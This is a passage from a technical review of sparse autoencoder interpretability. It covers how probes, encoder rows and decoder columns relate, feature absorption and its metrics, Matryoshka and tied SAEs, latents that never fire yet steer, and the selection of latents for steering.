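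If a coordinate's values double, its entry in the pattern doubles and its entry in the ideal filter halves. So to convert vectors computed on unit-variance coordinates back to the original scale, the researcher multiplies each pattern entry by that coordinate's standard deviation and divides each probe weight by it.

### Encoder rows are not trained as probes

The rule is weaker when it pairs probes with encoder rows. A probe learns from labels to separate two classes, while an SAE's encoder is trained without labels, under an objective that rewards accurate reconstruction from few active latents. The encoder also has to work on every kind of text in the SAE's training data, whereas a probe only has to cancel the distractors in one data set.

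Encoder rows seem to stay much closer to their patterns than probes do. The typical cosine between encoder rows and decoder columns was about 0.5 to 0.8 in most of the SAEs discussed earlier. The cosines between probes and differences in means in language models are much lower, from about 0.07 in *How Language Models Choose Sides* to 0.46 in Sadeghi and Becker's work. Perhaps encoder rows stay closer because the bias and the selection rule handle some of the interference.

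This limits how well a probe can match an encoder row. Suppose a latent's decoder column equals the difference in means, and that column has a cosine of 0.8 with the latent's encoder row and 0.25 with the probe. The cosine between the probe and the encoder row can then be no higher than 0.78 and could be as low as −0.38, even though the latent has captured the concept's pattern perfectly.

A low cosine between a probe and an encoder row is also weak evidence of a mismatch, because training only loosely determines a probe's direction. In *Concept Boundary Vectors*, Walker (2024) rotated classifier vectors in two and three dimensions, and the classification loss stayed low over a considerable range of angles. Haufe and colleagues often obtained quite different filters from recordings of the same person in the same session, while the patterns were fairly stable. To find out which feature a probe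 detects, it is therefore usually safer to convert the probe into a pattern and search the decoder columns than to compare its raw weights with encoder rows.

### No direct test on language-model SAEs

No published study appears to have tested the rule on language-model SAEs. Sadeghi and Becker say they did not study SAE features. Liu and Deng compare encoder rows with decoder columns but not with concept vectors, and Bal compares concept directions with decoder columns only. Chanin and colleagues' first-letter experiment paired probes with encoder rows, as the rule recommends, but it doesn't show that decoder columns would have done worse.

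Some earlier results fit the rule. On Qwen3-1.7B, the refusal probe matched latent 2191's decoder column much less closely than a vector trained to produce refusal openings did, as expected if the probe is largely a filter. Miao and colleagues steered Llama more strongly after projecting their refusal probe onto a set of decoder columns, possibly because the projection removed parts of the probe that only cancelled noise. Neither experiment was designed to distinguish this explanation from others, such as the probe mixing several features.

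The filter–pattern account would not be difficult to test directly. For a few hundred concepts, a researcher could compute a difference in means and a probe from the same texts, compare both with the encoder rows and the decoder columns, and check how well the latent selected by each of the four comparisons detects the concept in new text. If the account is right, decoder matching should work better with the difference in means than with the probe, especially for concepts where the two vectors are far apart.

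## How absorption lets a good decoder match miss most of a concept

A latent's decoder column can point almost exactly along a concept's difference in means even though the latent fires on only a tenth of the texts with the concept. Feature absorption can cause this when a specific feature (the child) implies a more general one (the parent), as "labrador" implies "dog" and the word "short" implies "starts with S". After absorption, the child's latent adds the parent's direction along with its own, and the parent's latent stays off when the child is present.

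### Why absorption lowers the training loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption pays in a simple case. The parent $f_1$ and the child $f_2$ are perpendicular directions of length 1. Some activations equal $f_1$, others equal $f_1 + f_2$, and $f_2$ never appears alone. The SAE uses ReLU without biases, and a number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \qquad e_2 = f_2, \qquad d_1 = f_1, \qquad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

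At $\delta = 0$, each latent reads and writes its own feature. Raising $\delta$ changes only the parent's encoder row and the child's decoder column.

On $x = f_1$, the parent's latent has an activation of 1 and the child's has 0, so the reconstruction is $f_1$. On $x = f_1 + f_2$, the activations are $z_1 = 1 - \delta$ and $z_2 = 1$, which gives

$$\hat{x} = (1-\delta) f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2.$$

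The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$. The sparsity cost is not constant, however. If the parent appears alone with probability $p_{10}$ and with the child with probability $p_{11}$, the average sum of the two latent activations is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}.$$

An $L_1$ penalty falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so it pushes training towards full absorption. An $L_0$ penalty does not fall until $\delta$ reaches 1, when inputs with the child need one active latent instead of two.

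The proof allows the child's decoder column to grow longer without penalty. If the SAE keeps its columns at length 1, as many do, the child's latent has to fire more strongly to compensate. On inputs with both features, the two activations then sum to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still falls, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$. A small SAE in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* ended up almost exactly at $\delta = 1$, with activations of 0 for the parent's latent and 1.42 for the child's.

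Absorption is often incomplete. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its latent still fired at 0.22 on an input with both features at full strength, but not at all when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. The child's latent adds a fixed amount of the parent's direction, and the parent's latent adds more when that isn't enough. Absorption can also happen when the child doesn't always imply the parent. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time. The parent's latent fired at 0.61 when both were present under a weak sparsity penalty, but didn't fire when the penalty was four times as large.

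Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, gives a more general result that doesn't assume perpendicular features. In an ideal solution to the $L_1$ problem, where no encoder limits the choice of latent activations, any two latents with different decoder columns must each sometimes fire without the other.

The reason is a condition on each pair of latents. It concerns one latent's activation, with its mean subtracted and the result rescaled so that "off" becomes −1. While the other latent is off, the range of this rescaled activation must include minus the cosine between the two decoder columns. If a "labrador" latent fires only when a "dog" latent does, it is always off when "dog" is off. Its rescaled activation is then always −1, so the cosine must be 1. Absorption avoids this by stopping the "dog" latent from firing when the "labrador" latent does, so that "dog"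 fires only for dogs that have no latent of their own.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents on the kind of text used for training. There were violations on French and German Wikipedia and on code. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words fired so widely that it was on whenever a latent for words like "as" was. The gaps in a latent's firing therefore depend on the SAE's training text, and a researcher whose labelled texts are very different from it may find other overlaps. Dorrell's condition is necessary for an optimum but doesn't guarantee one, and a trained encoder may not reach the ideal solution. Still, the absence of a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs is poor evidence that the model has no general "dog" feature.

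### A decoder cosine of 0.96 with 10% recall

At $\delta = 1$, the parent's latent has a decoder cosine of 1.0 with $f_1$ and an encoder cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.71. Neither cosine measures how often the child is present, which determines how much the latent misses.

A constructed example shows how much that can be. Suppose that $f_1$ is present in every text with the concept and in no others. It has ten children, $c_1, \dots, c_{10}$, which have length 1 and are perpendicular to $f_1$ and to each other. Each appears in 9% of the positive texts, and no text has more than one, so 90% of the positives contain a child. The SAE has fully absorbed all ten:

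$$e_{\text{parent}} = f_1 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} c_i, \qquad d_{\text{parent}} = f_1, \qquad e_i = c_i, \qquad d_i = f_1 + c_i.$$

If everything else cancels between the two groups of texts, the difference in means is

$$v = f_1 + 0.09 \sum_{i=1}^{10} c_i,$$

which has length $\sqrt{1 + 10 \times 0.09^2} = 1.04$. The parent's decoder cosine is therefore $1/1.04$, or 0.96. Its encoder row has length $\sqrt{11}$ and a dot product with $v$ of only $1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, so its encoder cosine is 0.03. The latent fires on the 10% of positives that contain no child.

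The table adds two variations, one with a single common child and one with ten rare children.

| Constructed case | Latent | Decoder cosine | Encoder cosine | Recall | $F_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten children, in 90% of positives together | Parent | 0.96 | 0.03 | 10% | 0.18 |
| | Each child | 0.74 | 0.09 | 9% | 0.17 |
| One child, in 45% of positives | Parent | 0.91 | 0.35 | 55% | 0.71 |
| | Child | 0.93 | 0.41 | 45% | 0.62 |
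| Ten children, in 5% of positives together | Parent | 1.00 | 0.29 | 95% | 0.97 |
| | Each child | 0.71 | 0.005 | 0.5% | 0.01 |

In the first case, decoder matching selects the parent's latent, with a cosine that most researchers would call excellent, while encoder matching selects one of the children. The parent also has the highest $F_1$, though only barely, and its score of 0.18 clearly indicates that no single latent covers the concept. All eleven latents together cover it perfectly. The matching-pursuit method of Klotz and colleagues would find all eleven in this idealised setting, but a group limited to three latents would reach only 28% recall.

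More generally, if $n$ equally common children together cover a share $s$ of the positives, the parent's decoder cosine is $1/\sqrt{1 + s^2/n}$. With a hundred children and $s = 0.9$, the cosine is 0.996, but recall is still 10%. So a high decoder cosine is almost no evidence about recall when a concept has many children.

The encoder cosine doesn't measure recall either. In the last case of the table, the parent's latent fires on 95% of the positives, but its encoder cosine is only 0.29. Each absorbed child adds a component of the same size to the encoder row, whether the child is in half of the texts or one in a thousand. The last case is probably closer to ordinary absorption than the first, since Karvonen and colleagues illustrate absorption with a "starts with S" latent that misses 5% of its tokens.

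In the case with one common child, both cosines choose the wrong latent. The child's latent scores higher on the decoder (0.93 against 0.91) and on the encoder (0.41 against 0.35), but the parent's fires on more of the positives and has the higher $F_1$. The difference in means causes this because it includes 45% of the child's direction. If the child's own contribution to the activation is $r$ times as long as the parent's, both cosines switch to the child once its share of the positives exceeds

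$$\frac{1}{1 + \sqrt{1 + r^2}}.$$

That is 41% for $r = 1$ and about 16% for $r = 5$, while $F_1$ switches only at 50%. The difference in mean activation can also favour the child, because the child's latent fires more strongly when decoder columns have length 1.

A probe may avoid this error because $f_1$ alone separates the two classes, so the probe could learn to point along $f_1$ and give the child little weight. The parent's latent would then score 1.0 on the decoder and 0.71 on the encoder, while the child's latent would score 0.71 on the decoder and 0 on the encoder. This is an exception to the rule that decoder columns work best with differences in means, and it occurs because the child is a real and common part of the positive texts.

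### Latent 6510 and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a Gemma Scope SAE, where latent 6510 detects words that start with S. The latent fires on most such words but not on "short", although the probe classifies the word correctly and Gemma-2-2B can spell it. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT", fires instead.

Latent 1085's decoder column has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words that activate it, so the two add similar amounts of the probe's direction to the activation.

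To find out whether the model uses this contribution, they set each active latent to zero in turn and measured the model's score for the right letter minus its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this difference by more than 6, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. The drop could have occurred because the model needs to know which word it is spelling, so they removed the component of latent 1085's column along the probe and repeated the experiment. Zeroing the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore relying on the "starts with S" part of the "short" latent.

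These two experiments are convincing for one word in one SAE, and they show a practical difficulty with decoder matching. Absorbing latents typically have cosines of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe, while the best of 16,384 random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would reach about 0.08. Many absorbing latents would therefore be hard to tell from chance matches in a decoder ranking, even though they carry the concept on tokens where the main latent doesn't fire. Their cosines are much lower than the 0.71 in the constructed example, presumably because a word like "short" adds much more to the activation than its first letter does.

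### The absorption rate and what it leaves out

Chanin and colleagues turn the "short" experiment into a metric, the absorption rate, which they compute for each letter:

1. Find the letter's main latents with k-sparse probing, adding a latent only if it raises $F_1$ by more than 0.03. This keeps ordinary splits, such as capital and lowercase L, from counting as absorption.
2. Collect the tokens on which every main latent is silent but the probe is correct. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
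3. Estimate how much each active latent affects the model's answer on these tokens, using a faster approximation to zeroing latents one at a time.
4. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect leads the next one by at least 1.0 and has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe.
5. Divide the number of cases by the number of tokens that the probe correctly identifies as having the letter.

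They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of Gemma Scope SAEs and some they trained on small Qwen and Llama models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. The rate varied greatly between letters, with no clear pattern by layer.

The thresholds came from manual inspection, but the results aren't very sensitive to them. For example, any required lead between 0.5 and 3.0 should reportedly work about as well as 1.0. But a cosine of 0.025 barely exceeds the 0.02 expected of a typical random direction, so most of the evidence comes from the effect on the model's answer.

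The metric undercounts absorption by design. It misses partial absorption because it excludes any token on which a main latent fires, even weakly. It also misses cases where two or more latents share the parent's direction, because none of them clearly exceeds the others. It doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so changing the word's activation has little effect. Absorption may well continue in those layers.

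For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues replaced the intervention with a calculation, which *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes as more consistent across layers. If $p$ is the probe's direction, latent $j$ supplies a share

$$\frac{z_j\,(d_j \cdot p)}{x \cdot p}$$

of the activation's projection onto the probe. In Chanin and colleagues' two-feature model, with $p = f_1$, the child's latent supplies exactly $\delta$. The original metric can only count cases where $\delta$ is 1, but this share also registers $\delta = 0.5$. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports two scores based on it. The mean score measures how much other latents contribute when the main ones fall short of the full projection. The full score requires the main latents to be essentially at zero and one other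 latent to supply at least 40%.

The calculation is fast and works in every layer, but it doesn't show that the model uses the absorbed direction. It is still useful for matching, because a researcher can replace $p$ with any concept vector, collect the positive texts on which the matched latent doesn't activate, and list the latents with the largest shares. On "short", latent 1085 should rank near the top even though its decoder cosine is unremarkable.

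### Can the weights reveal absorption?

Absorption changes the parent's encoder row but not its decoder column, so Chanin and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the two might help detect absorption. In the simple model, the cosine between the row and the column is $1/\sqrt{1+n}$ with $n$ fully absorbed children, which is 0.71 for one child and 0.30 for ten.

However, a low cosine can have other causes, because an encoder row also tilts away from overlapping features that are not hierarchically related to its own. A more specific test would be to look for a pair of latents with similar decoder columns and opposed encoder rows. A fully absorbed parent and child have a decoder cosine of 0.71 and an encoder cosine of −0.71.

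Even this pattern is ambiguous. Suppose a model really has two features, along $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, that never appear together. The ideal encoder row for the first must have a dot product of 1 with $f_1$ and 0 with $f_1 + f_2$, so it is $f_1 - f_2$. The ideal row for the second is $f_2$. These are exactly the weights of the fully absorbed SAE, so no test on this pair's weights alone can tell whether the SAE has found both features correctly or missed part of the general one.

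A high encoder–decoder cosine is more informative, because it makes large holes of this kind unlikely, but it doesn't show that the latent represents only one feature. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show in *Feature Hedging* that an SAE with too few latents mixes correlated features into one latent. When they trained a single-latent SAE on a parent and a child feature, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. The encoder and decoder contained the same mixture, so their cosine was still high.

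Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, overlook this when they rule out hedging in an SAE for Pythia-160M because its relevant latents have a median encoder–decoder cosine of 0.94. That figure is better evidence against the holes Chanin and colleagues describe. *HiPACE* also uses "absorption" for something else, a family of children collapsing into one parent latent. If $k$ children are active, each with its own component of length $\alpha$, separate latents cost $\lambda k$ in sparsity. A single parent latent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$, so it is cheaper once

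$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

A collapse like this would leave "apple" or "pear" without a latent, while the "fruit" latent would fire on every fruit. The collapse could never be beneficial in the ten-child example, where only one child is active at a time. The two uses of the word therefore imply opposite failures for someone matching a general concept.

Testing a latent on text can settle questions that its weights can't. A comment on *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* proposes ranking inputs by their projection onto the latent's decoder column and comparing the top-ranked inputs with those that activate the latent. On "short", the projection onto latent 6510's column should be large even though the latent doesn't activate. Other overlapping features also produce large projections, so someone still has to read the inputs. Nobody in the discussion reports trying this method.

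A researcher with two SAEs could compare their firing instead. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse an ideal case in which one SAE keeps the general and specific latents separate and the other has absorbed part of the general one. They match latents by using optimal transport to move activation energy (the average squared activation) from one SAE to the other. In this case, the share of the general latent's energy that moves to the absorbing latent is exactly the absorbed share. In practice, it is hard to know whether the reference SAE is free of absorption, and the energy can also move to any of the other latents.

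### Matryoshka SAEs

A narrower SAE has less room for children's latents, so it has less absorption. But Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that hedging gets worse as an SAE gets narrower, so changing only the width reduces one problem but worsens the other. Even their widest SAE for Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents, had some hedging.

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, change the training loss instead. They divide the latents into nested groups, like Russian dolls, and train each group to reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it:

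$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|^2,$$

where $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. (The formula leaves out the usual means of enforcing sparsity and reviving inactive latents.) The smallest group has to cover everything with few latents, so it tends to learn general features.

The two-feature model shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the inner group contains only the parent's latent. On an input with both features, the inner reconstruction is $(1-\delta) f_1$ and its squared error is $1 + \delta^2$, which increases with absorption. With an $L_1$ penalty of weight $\lambda$ at both levels, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is $\delta^2 - 2\lambda\delta$, which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the parent's latent loses only a tenth of its activation when the child appears, instead of all of it.

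The gaps that Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues want to prevent appear in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. In a toy model with a hierarchy of features, a standard SAE developed the same kind of gap, while a Matryoshka SAE's parent latents kept firing alongside their child latents. On Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much lower absorption rates than standard ones but reconstructed activations slightly less well.

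However, an inner group is itself a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso point out that hedging adds some of each child to the parent's encoder row while absorption subtracts it, so they gave each nested loss its own weight to balance the two. In a toy model with three children, an inner weight of 0.25 produced an almost perfect SAE. On Gemma-2-2B, they weighted each inner loss about 0.75 times as much as the next one out. This improved sparse probing and some other scores over both standard and ordinary Matryoshka SAEs, and absorption stayed low. However, one weight per level can't balance every family of features, because the right balance depends on how often each child appears.

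Hedging often harms matching less than absorption does. A latent that contains a quarter as much of the child as of the parent still has a cosine of 0.97 with the parent, and it fires whether or not the child is present.

### Tied weights and the right sparsity

Tying the encoder to the decoder prevents this form of absorption, which requires the parent's latent to have $f_1 - f_2$ as its encoder row and $f_1$ as its decoder column. Tying also makes the encoder and decoder cosines equal, so it doesn't matter which one is used for matching. The drawback is that an encoder row can't tilt away from overlapping features unless its decoder column does too. In *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*, a tied SAE recovered ten overlapping features in nine dimensions, but its reconstruction was no longer perfect.

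Tied SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B still showed something like absorption. *Broken Latents* traces a possible cause in toy models, where tied SAEs work unless they have fewer latents than features. With 5 latents for 20 features, the latents for two children each included some of the parent and a negative amount of the other child. These mixed latents fired strongly on their main feature and weakly on the parent alone, so a histogram of their activations had several peaks. Penalising the weak activations repaired the toy SAE, but the method didn't work well on real language models, possibly because the peaks overlap.

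The number of latents allowed to fire also matters. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on 50 synthetic features, of which 11 were active on average. The SAE learned every feature when 11 latents could fire. With 18, many latents were still correct, but with 5, every latent mixed correlated features. These mixtures gave a lower reconstruction error than the true features would have at that sparsity (2.73 against 4.88), so training would not remove them. The mixing damages the decoder columns themselves, which makes decoder cosine less reliable, as well as the other measures.

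Allowing too few active latents may also explain part of the evidence that TopK-style SAEs absorb features. In one of Chanin and colleagues' toy models, 12 features with known probabilities produce an average of 2.14 active features per input, but the SAE could use only 2 latents per input. Full absorption lowers the average number of latents needed to 1.90. The experiment doesn't show whether absorption would persist if the SAE were allowed enough active latents to represent both parent and child.

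In a real model, nobody knows the right number of active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by projecting ordinary activations onto all the decoder columns and looking at a latent well down the ranking. If the columns are clean, that latent should have almost no projection. In their toy models, this projection was smallest when the number of active latents was equal to or slightly above the true number of active features. In Gemma-2-2B, the best number by this measure also gave the best sparse probing results. They conclude that most SAEs in common use allow too few active latents.

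## Latents that match a concept, never fire for it and can still steer it

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, and the latent for the more general feature usually still fires in some cases. Bal found latents that never fire for their matched feature, even without such a hierarchy. The experiments use a toy model with known feature directions, so they don't depend on probes or labelled text. In some matches, the decoder column points almost exactly along the feature's direction and can steer the feature, even though the latent never fires for it.

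### Thirty-two features in eight dimensions

The toy model squeezes 32 features into an 8-dimensional activation and then tries to recover them:

$$x = Wa, \qquad \hat{a} = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}x + b).$$

Here $a$ lists the features' strengths, and column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Each feature is absent from 95% of inputs and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Bal gave later features less weight in the training loss, and the model learned to drop the ten least important ones and represent the other 22 well.

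Bal then trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on these activations, with either 4 or 13 latents active at a time. Inputs contain 1.6 features on average, so 13 is far too many. Using 13 active latents improved the reconstruction (a squared error of 0.0003 against 0.011) but made the dictionary worse.

For each of the 22 features, Bal picked the latent with the highest unsigned decoder cosine and counted the feature as recovered if that cosine was at least 0.90. Each matched latent then went through three tests:

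- Fired fraction: the share of 500 inputs containing only that feature on which the latent fires.
- Ablation specificity: how much the model's output for the feature falls when the latent's activation is set to zero, divided by the average change in the other features' outputs.
- Steering specificity: the same ratio for the rise in the feature's output when the feature is absent and the latent is pushed in the direction of the match.

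A specificity of 1 means that the intervention changes the other features as much as the target.

### Why the 77% figure is misleading

In the first run, 17 of the 22 matched latents in the $k = 13$ SAE never fired for their feature. In the $k = 4$ SAE, only 2 of 22 never fired, but both had cosines above 0.9999. Bal calls a matched latent that never fires "causally inert". The 17 inert latents are 77% of all 22 matches, and only one of them, the match for feature 20 at 0.92, passed the 0.90 bar. The abstract, however, says that up to 77% of the features that passed the bar were causally inert.

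Even that match could be a coincidence, because high cosines are common in 8 dimensions. If the 128 decoder columns were random directions, the best match for a feature would typically have an unsigned cosine of 0.83, and about 11% of features would pass the threshold. The $k = 13$ SAEs also recovered 11% of the features on average. By this measure, they matched the features no better than random columns would, so it isn't surprising that most of the matched latents didn't fire.

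Bal later removed the sources of numerical variation from the code and retrained both SAEs. The new results are much better evidence.

| Second run | $k = 4$ | $k = 13$ |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Recovered, but the latent never fires | 2 | 3 |
| Cosines of the latents that never fire | 0.9997, 0.9998 | 0.986, 0.994, 0.9995 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |
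| Median steering specificity | 38 | 17 |

Chance can't explain cosines this high. Among the latents that did fire, those with higher cosines tended to have higher ablation specificity, with a correlation of 0.86 in the good SAE and 0.47 in the poor one. Decoder cosine was therefore a weaker guide to specificity in the poor SAE, where checking was most needed, though each correlation is based on only about twenty latents.

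The recovery rate of the $k = 13$ SAE rose from 11% to 82% between the runs. Bal says the new code converged to different weights. But the rate varied by only about 6 percentage points across three random seeds in the first run, so something else may also have changed. Neither 77% nor 17% reliably estimates how often this failure occurs, but the second run shows that it can happen even when the cosine is nearly perfect.

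### Two features on one axis

All five silent latents in the second run have the same explanation. Features 1 and 8 have a cosine of −0.9998, so they share one axis and point in opposite directions along it. If $u$ is the direction of feature 1, and both columns of $W$ have length 1, an activation that contains only these two features is roughly

$$x = (a_1 - a_8)\,u.$$

Latent 78 has a decoder column along $u$ and a pre-activation of $(a_1 - a_8)(e_{78} \cdot u) + b_{78}$. This is positive when only feature 1 is present and negative when only feature 8 is present, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The latent fired on every input with feature 1, with an ablation specificity of 535, and on no input with feature 8. But its unsigned cosine with feature 8 was 0.9997, so Bal's matching rule assigned it to both features. The same happened with latent 22 in the same SAE for features 0 and 5.

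The reported reconstruction error casts doubt on Bal's conclusion that the SAE learned one latent per shared axis and that better training would only make the SAE match the axis more precisely, without removing the problem. A feature with a direction of length 1 that appears in 5% of inputs contributes about 0.017 to the average squared length of the activations. If the $k = 4$ SAE failed to reconstruct features 5 and 8, its squared error would be at least 0.033, three times the 0.011 that Bal reports for SAEs of this kind, so other latents must fire for these two features.

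One of those latents may well point along feature 8. Because activations are non-negative, an SAE covers both ends of an axis most efficiently with two latents whose decoder columns are opposite. Even if the second latent had a cosine of 0.999 with feature 8, unsigned matching would still have chosen latent 78, whose absolute cosine is 0.9997. Signed matching would show whether the SAE lacks a latent for feature 8 or unsigned matching missed it, but Bal doesn't report the highest signed cosine.

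Opposite latents also occur in SAEs trained on real models. Dorrell shows that an ideal SAE with non-negative activations splits a dense variable, one that is rarely zero, between two latents with opposite decoder columns. *AbsTopK* (2025) argues that non-negativity either splits two-sided concepts, such as positive and negative sentiment, in this way or loses one side. It keeps the activations with the largest absolute values, so a single latent can be positive for one end of an axis and negative for the other. Dorrell notes that the opposite pairs then disappear. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has the same aim but learns thresholds for each latent. It points out that splitting uses two latents for every two-sided concept.

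If an SAE's latents can have negative activations, the unsigned cosine is appropriate for matching, because one latent can fire for both ends of the concept. For the more common SAEs with non-negative activations, it is better to list the latents with the most positive and most negative cosines separately.

### Losing the competition for a place

A latent in a TopK SAE can also be silent because other latents have higher pre-activations. Bal thinks this caused most of the seventeen silent matches in the first run. But many of those matches may be wrong, because most of their cosines were low enough to arise by chance.

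The second run adds only one borderline case, a feature that passed the 0.90 bar on a Windows computer, at a cosine of 0.924, but whose latent never fired. On Linux, the same code recovered one fewer feature and found one fewer silent latent. Tiny rounding differences changed the result, which is plausible for a latent that loses its place by a small margin.

A researcher can spot a latent matched to two features with opposite signs from the table of matches, without running any inputs. Finding a latent that loses the competition requires encoding some activations that contain the feature and checking whether the latent fires. This check takes a single pass through the encoder and also catches the opposite-sign cases, so there is little reason to skip it.

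### Reading and writing come apart

Setting latent 78 to zero has no effect on feature 8, because the latent is already at zero whenever only feature 8 is present. But pushing the latent in the negative direction raises the model's output for feature 8 with a specificity of 310. The specificity is 203 for latent 22 and feature 5, and between 143 and 261 for the three cases in the $k = 13$ SAE. All five values are far above the medians of 38 and 17.

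The vector $-d_{78}$ is almost identical to the direction of feature 8, so adding it is nearly the same as adding the feature. The toy model measures each feature by taking a dot product with the feature's direction, so a decoder cosine near 1 almost guarantees a strong effect on the right output. The experiment shows that latent 78's decoder column is a good steering vector for feature 8, but it doesn't show that the latent represents the feature, because the encoder can never give the latent a negative activation.

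Adding a multiple of $d_j$ can add a concept whether or not the latent fires, but setting a silent latent to zero can't remove the concept, because the latent is already zero. A researcher who tries to suppress deception by switching off a silent "deception" latent will see no change and may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the concept. Removing the activation's component along $d_j$ would avoid this problem, since it doesn't involve the encoder.

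These experiments use one toy model and one seed per SAE, and the tests present one feature at a time. Bal counts five opposite-sign pairs across the two SAEs, but two pairs appear in both, so only three pairs of features are distinct. In GPT-2 small, one of the seven matches that met a lower threshold also never fired for its concept.

### What activates a latent and what it promotes

Language models show a similar split without any need for opposite features. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each latent they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder column promotes most, and then computed two scores:

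- The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly that also appear on this list.
- The output score is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, with a small correction for its rank, after they strongly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and latents in between scored low on both.

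A latent in layer 8 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it more made the model repeat the word "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an output score of 0.81 and an input score of zero. Steering with it at the right strength made the model write fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

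The input score measures whether a latent fires on the same tokens that its decoder column promotes, so a latent can have a clear trigger and still score zero. For example, a latent that fires on "her long brown" and promotes "hair" would score zero, even though it could be an excellent detector of places where hair is about to come up.

Liu and Deng found further evidence that decoder columns show what a latent writes. They took latents from Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B whose columns promote a coherent set of tokens, and paired each with a comparable latent without such a set. They then set each latent to zero on text where it fired and measured the change in the model's score for that latent's top token. The change was larger for the latent with the coherent set in 88–100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 for these latents and between 0.02 and 0.13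 for the comparison latents.

### Choosing latents that steer

Selecting latents by output score improves steering, but by less than the two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report on AxBench, which rates steered text from 0 to 2. They compared their filtered latents with scores that Wu and colleagues had published, and their own unfiltered latents already beat those scores.

| AxBench steering score, Gemma-2-9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
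|---|---|---|
| Latents as reported by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Latents as rerun by Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | 0.602 | 0.580 |

The filter raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 compared with the unfiltered rerun. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose latent failed the test, while the scores for difference in means and LoRA include all concepts, so some of the remaining gain may come from dropping difficult concepts.

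Jørgensen and Hansen found evidence against Arad and colleagues' conclusion that the inputs that activate a latent are a poor guide to whether it will steer well. They matched latents to Stack Exchange tags by firing and kept only those with an output score of at least 0.001. On several forums, these latents steered Gemma-2-9B almost as well as LoRA. Performance fell only modestly when they dropped the output-score filter.

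Several differences could explain the disagreement. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the steering strength for each latent and kept only the 50 best matches, and their concepts were simple tags such as "baseball". Prompting also worked better with these tags than with AxBench's longer descriptions, so the concepts were probably easier. Matching by topic may also favour latents that both fire on the concept and promote it, since a latent that fires throughout posts about baseball is likely to promote baseball words. The input score, which compares individual tokens, can miss this connection.

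Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, compared whole SAEs instead of individual latents. They trained 90 SAEs on three models and measured interpretability by how well a language model could predict when a latent fires from a description of it. SAEs with more interpretable latents tended to steer better, but the rank correlation was only 0.30, which means that the more interpretable SAE steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. The relationship was strongest in the sparsest SAEs and disappeared in those with several hundred active latents.

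Wang and colleagues also selected latents by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. They report that latents selected this way steer 52.5% better than those selected by output score, but their average scores for the three models imply an improvement of about 30%. Interpretability didn't predict how much an SAE gained from this selection. This doesn't show that interpretability is irrelevant to how well the selected latents steer, though they come close to claiming that.

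### Whether geometry predicts steering

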